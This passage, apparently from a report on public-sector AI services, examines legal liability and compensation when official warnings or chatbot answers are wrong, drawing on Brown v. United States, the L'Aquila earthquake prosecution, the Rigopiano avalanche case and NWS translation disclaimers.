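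There is a good reason for these rules. If a wrong answer could change what people owe, two neighbours with the same income might pay different tax because only one had asked the chatbot. But the rules make the person who asked bear the loss, even though the agency had a better chance of spotting the error.

### Forecasts, lighthouses and claims against the US government

People harmed by a wrong warning usually want damages rather than a benefit. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for harm that its employees cause through carelessness, but it has exceptions. Two of them matter here:

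- The misrepresentation exception bars claims that arise from false statements, including careless ones.
- The discretionary-function exception bars claims about choices that the law leaves to an agency, such as how much to spend on a service, even if the agency chose badly.

After Hurricane Audrey struck Louisiana in 1957, relatives of people who died there sued over the Weather Bureau's warnings. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1966), the trial court in the test case found that the government had not been negligent and had not caused the deaths, and that both exceptions barred the claim anyway. The appeals court upheld the findings on negligence and cause, which were enough to defeat the claim.

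In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit went further, rejecting the claim even though it assumed that the government had been careless. Two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, at noon on 21 November 1980 after hearing a forecast of good weather for Georges Bank. The first gale warning came at 5 am the next day, when the boats were already in the storm and could not turn back. Winds later passed 70 knots, and four men died. A weather buoy on Georges Bank had been sending erratic wind data since September, so the government's forecasting centre had stopped passing it on. The trial court found that the government should have repaired or replaced the buoy, and that with accurate data it should have forecast the storm in time.

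The appeals court reversed the judgment under the discretionary-function exception. How many buoys to maintain is a question of resources, and the judges did not want courts to decide how good a forecast has to be. They reasoned that forecasts often fail and that a few successful claims could place an unlimited burden on public funds. They also held that the agency could choose not to tell mariners it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. An agency whose chatbot has lost its alert feed may therefore have no legal duty to tell users, although it plainly should tell them.

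The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit followed *Brown* and added that forecasters have to weigh the dangers of warning too often. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the US Department of Justice lists similar claims that failed, including one about the lack of a riptide warning.

The judges in *Brown* distinguished an earlier case about a lighthouse. The Coast Guard did not have to provide the light, but it had advertised the light to sailors and then carelessly let it go out. The Coast Guard was liable because it had led sailors to believe the light was working.

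A generated service could fail in either way. A poor forecast from an underfunded model resembles the missing buoy data. A chatbot that reports "no active alerts" when its feed is broken looks more like the lighthouse, because it tells people that a working check has taken place. But its answer is also false, so the misrepresentation exception might bar the claim instead. The more clearly an error is a misstatement of fact, the more likely this exception is to apply, even though the other exception becomes less likely to.

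The First Circuit also worried that liability could discourage public services. If the Coast Guard had to pay whenever a single buoy was inadequate, an official who could not afford three buoys might place none. Similarly, an agency that had to pay for every translation error might publish only in English. Another federal appeals court had taken the opposite view, holding that once the Coast Guard marks a danger with a buoy, it must mark it fully, even if that takes two or three.

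### The L'Aquila prosecution

The leading prosecution over false reassurance concerned statements that officials and scientists made themselves, without AI. Crispi (2018) sets out the facts in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*. Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila since December 2008, with more than 100 in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, who measured radon gas, had predicted a strong shock, and people were frightened. The national Civil Protection Department called a meeting of its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, for 31 March.

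Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said in an interview that the shocks were normal for the area and that there was no danger. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* quotes him as saying that scientists kept telling him the situation was favourable because the shocks were releasing energy. He did not correct this at the press conference after the meeting.

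Two more shocks hit the city, one late on 5 April and the other soon after midnight. Residents had traditionally gone outdoors after a strong shock in case a worse one followed, but many stayed in that night. At 3:32 am a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. According to Eos, the charge was that the seven had assessed the risk poorly and falsely reassured the public, though some reports described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

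| Judgment | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years in prison | Guilty, six years in prison |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Acquitted | Guilty over 13 deaths and cleared over 16; two years, suspended |
| Court of Cassation, November 2015 | Acquittals confirmed | Conviction upheld |

In his 943-page statement of reasons, the trial judge held that the defendants had knowingly and uncritically joined a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection, according to Physics World. The appeal judges decided that the six experts had committed no crime. INGV, Italy's geophysics institute, reports that the Court of Cassation then rejected every appeal against their acquittal. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) confirms that De Bernardinis's conviction stood, and Mackinnon (2014) reports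 that his suspended sentence would not give him a criminal record.

The hardest question was whether a television interview could cause a death. The defence argued that the victims had freely chosen to stay indoors, and that this choice broke the link between the interview and their deaths. The trial court relied on an anthropologist's theory about how official communication shapes behaviour. The appeal court rejected the theory because nobody had validated it scientifically. It relied instead on the common experience that people usually give weight to what an authority tells them, especially when the authority claims scientific support.

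That general rule was not enough to convict anyone. As Crispi explains, the courts used testimony to examine each victim separately:

1. Did the victim find the message reassuring?
2. Was it decisive in the choice to stay indoors?
3. If the victim had gone out, would they have stayed out until 3:32?

The appeal judges also looked for evidence that each victim used to leave home after a shock and had heard De Bernardinis himself speak. This helps to explain why they convicted him over some deaths but not others. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reported that it was then unclear why the judges had treated him differently from the scientists.

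In the end, the courts convicted De Bernardinis, who had reassured the public, but not the experts who had advised at the meeting. The prosecutor complained that this put all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection service. But the difference in treatment is fair if the advisers did not choose or approve his words. It also gives experts a reason to keep a written copy of their advice, in case an agency turns a careful assessment into a comforting summary.

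The case is hard to apply as a precedent to a chatbot that tells someone there is no danger, because no official has spoken those words. A prosecutor would have to find a careless act that led to the message, such as releasing the service after it failed a test or leaving a known fault in place. The approval record described in the previous section would be important evidence because it shows who knew about each risk.

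### Different outcomes for the families

In the civil cases that followed, compensation could depend heavily on proving what a person had heard and believed. L'Unione Sarda reports that a court in L'Aquila ordered the Italian prime minister's office to pay 30 claimants a total of €8 million because of De Bernardinis's statements. The court held that the office had a duty to supervise him because it headed the Civil Protection Department.

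The families of seven young people who died in an earthquake received no compensation. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) reports that a court upheld a decision clearing the prime minister's office and ordered the families to pay about €14,000 in legal costs. According to L'Indipendente (2024), the judges found that the students had stayed indoors by their own "incautious" choice and not because officials had reassured them.

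Families may have to return compensation they have already received. Blitz Quotidiano reports that after the 2014 acquittals, the head of Civil Protection demanded that some relatives repay theirs within 30 days, with interest. The case had not yet reached the Court of Cassation.

For a service that generates its answers, the log can supply some of the evidence these families needed. It can prove what a chatbot told somebody and when, but not what that person would have done otherwise. If the service doesn't record users' identities, claimants will need their own copy of the answer to show that they received it.

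### When the missing message is the fault

A more recent Italian case concerns information that a public body never issued. On 18 January 2017 an avalanche destroyed the Hotel Rigopiano in Abruzzo and killed 29 people. The region had not produced a map showing where avalanches were likely. In February 2026 an appeal court in Perugia sentenced three people. In its written reasons, the court called the missing map a definite cause of the disaster (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Rigopiano*). The judgment is not final, because the prosecutor appealed to the Court of Cassation in October (Caldi, 2026, *Rigopiano*).

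A lawyer for several of the Rigopiano families wants the region to pay €50 million. LaPresse (2025) quotes the lawyer as saying that the Court of Cassation had already confirmed the region's civil responsibility for failing to approve the map promptly. A missing translation would be harder to litigate than a missing map, although Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues link language barriers to harm in many kinds of disaster.

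*Brown* would lead to the opposite result, because it leaves an American agency free to decide how much information to provide. Withholding a service may therefore protect an official from liability in one country but expose them to it in another.

### "The authorized version" and readers who have no English

The NWS shows a disclaimer in the reader's language beside its automatic translations. In it, the agency warns of possible omissions and errors, declines to guarantee accuracy, and adds: "If there is any doubt, the English text is always the authorized version." Lawyers at the NWS's parent agency approved the wording.

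This helps people who read both languages, because it tells them which text to believe when the two differ. A reader with no English cannot use it, because they would have to doubt the translation and then find somebody to translate the English for them while a tornado approached. They might have no reason to doubt the translation, since Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge that one with a missing passage may still read fluently.

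The disclaimer is honest, and removing it would not make the translations more accurate. But it leaves the risk with the people least able to manage it. It may also add little legal protection for the agency, since US law already protects the government from most legal claims over weather warnings.

The agency could make the approved sentences authoritative in every language it has approved. If experts have approved the Spanish for "take shelter now", readers don't need to check the English. The disclaimer could then apply only to the parts a model translated, and could tell readers what to do if they are unsure, such as take shelter first and check afterwards. A phone line with an interpreter would help with slower dangers, such as a flood expected the next day.

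### Can a signature shift the blame?

A reviewer's signature can protect an agency more than it protects the public. Part of Ben Green's criticism of human oversight, described earlier, is that agencies can blame the person who was supposed to oversee the system. In the earlier example of 500 drafts a day, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate would sign four dangerous drafts a day, or 1,000 in a working year of 250 days. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate would still sign 250 a year. Sooner or later one of those messages will hurt someone, and the reviewer who signed it will not have chosen the model, the workload or the time allowed for each draft.

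The usual reply is that people take more care when they have to sign. A named reviewer cannot assume that somebody else has checked the text, and has a personal reason to refuse a draft or ask for more time. A name also gives the public someone to question. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on the reviewer's time and authority. A careful reviewer with 72 seconds per draft and no power to stop a release can still miss most of the subtle errors.

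An agency can test whether signing makes reviewers more careful. For a month, it could publish the reviewer's name on a random half of the drafts, tell the reviewer beforehand which drafts will carry it, and plant errors in both halves. If the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors in the named drafts, signing improves care. The agency should also count needless changes and refusals, because a worried reviewer may reject good warnings.

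Fear of blame can also drive experts away. The Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* reports that international bodies thought the L'Aquila prosecution might deter scientists from advising governments. The six experts were cleared, but only after about five years of legal proceedings. An agency that wants good reviewers should promise to pay their legal costs if they act honestly.

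Discipline should depend on how reviewers used the time and powers they had. They should be disciplined for approving drafts without opening them or for hiding a known error. They should not be disciplined for missing a subtle error while working at a normal pace, even if the consequences are terrible, because the agency knew from its own tests how often that would happen when it released the service. The service's owner answers for the decision to release it. If managers cut the reading time below the tested minimum, they should answer for the errors that follow.

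### Protecting people who relied on an answer

Agencies can protect people who rely on a chatbot's wrong answer without treating that answer as law. In 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, recommended that agencies consider when people who rely in good faith on automated legal guidance should be protected from penalties. It also recommended that agencies let users obtain a dated written record of the conversation.

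This approach fits *Richmond*, because cancelling a penalty is different from paying a benefit that Congress has not authorised. The person who gave a house to their sister would still owe the tax, but not a penalty for failing to declare it on time. The agency could also waive interest and allow payment in instalments, if the law permits. If a person missed an appeal deadline, the best remedy may be to accept the late appeal, which puts them where they would have been with the right answer.

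Some losses need money. In the earlier benefits example, a wrong deadline cost a woman £3,000, and the owner allowed dangerous errors in 0.05% of answers. For 100,000 answers, that is 50 errors. If every one of them caused a loss of £3,000, full compensation would cost

50 × £3,000 = £150,000

or £1.50 per answer. This is exactly the average harm that the owner had agreed to accept from dangerous errors. Unless the agency sets that money aside, the people who receive the wrong answers will pay it. A federal agency in the United States would need authority from Congress to make such payments.

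A compensation scheme needs a simple test of whether a person relied on the wrong answer, or it will repeat the problems of the L'Aquila claims. The agency could accept a claim if the wrong answer appears in the log or a screenshot, the person's later actions were consistent with that answer, and the loss followed. It should not reject a claim just because the answer linked to the correct page, since people use a chatbot to avoid searching the guidance themselves.

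The agency should also tell users beforehand what protection they have. If it will not take responsibility for an answer about a deadline, the chatbot should say so in that answer and give a phone number, so that the person can get a reliable answer while there is still time to appeal.
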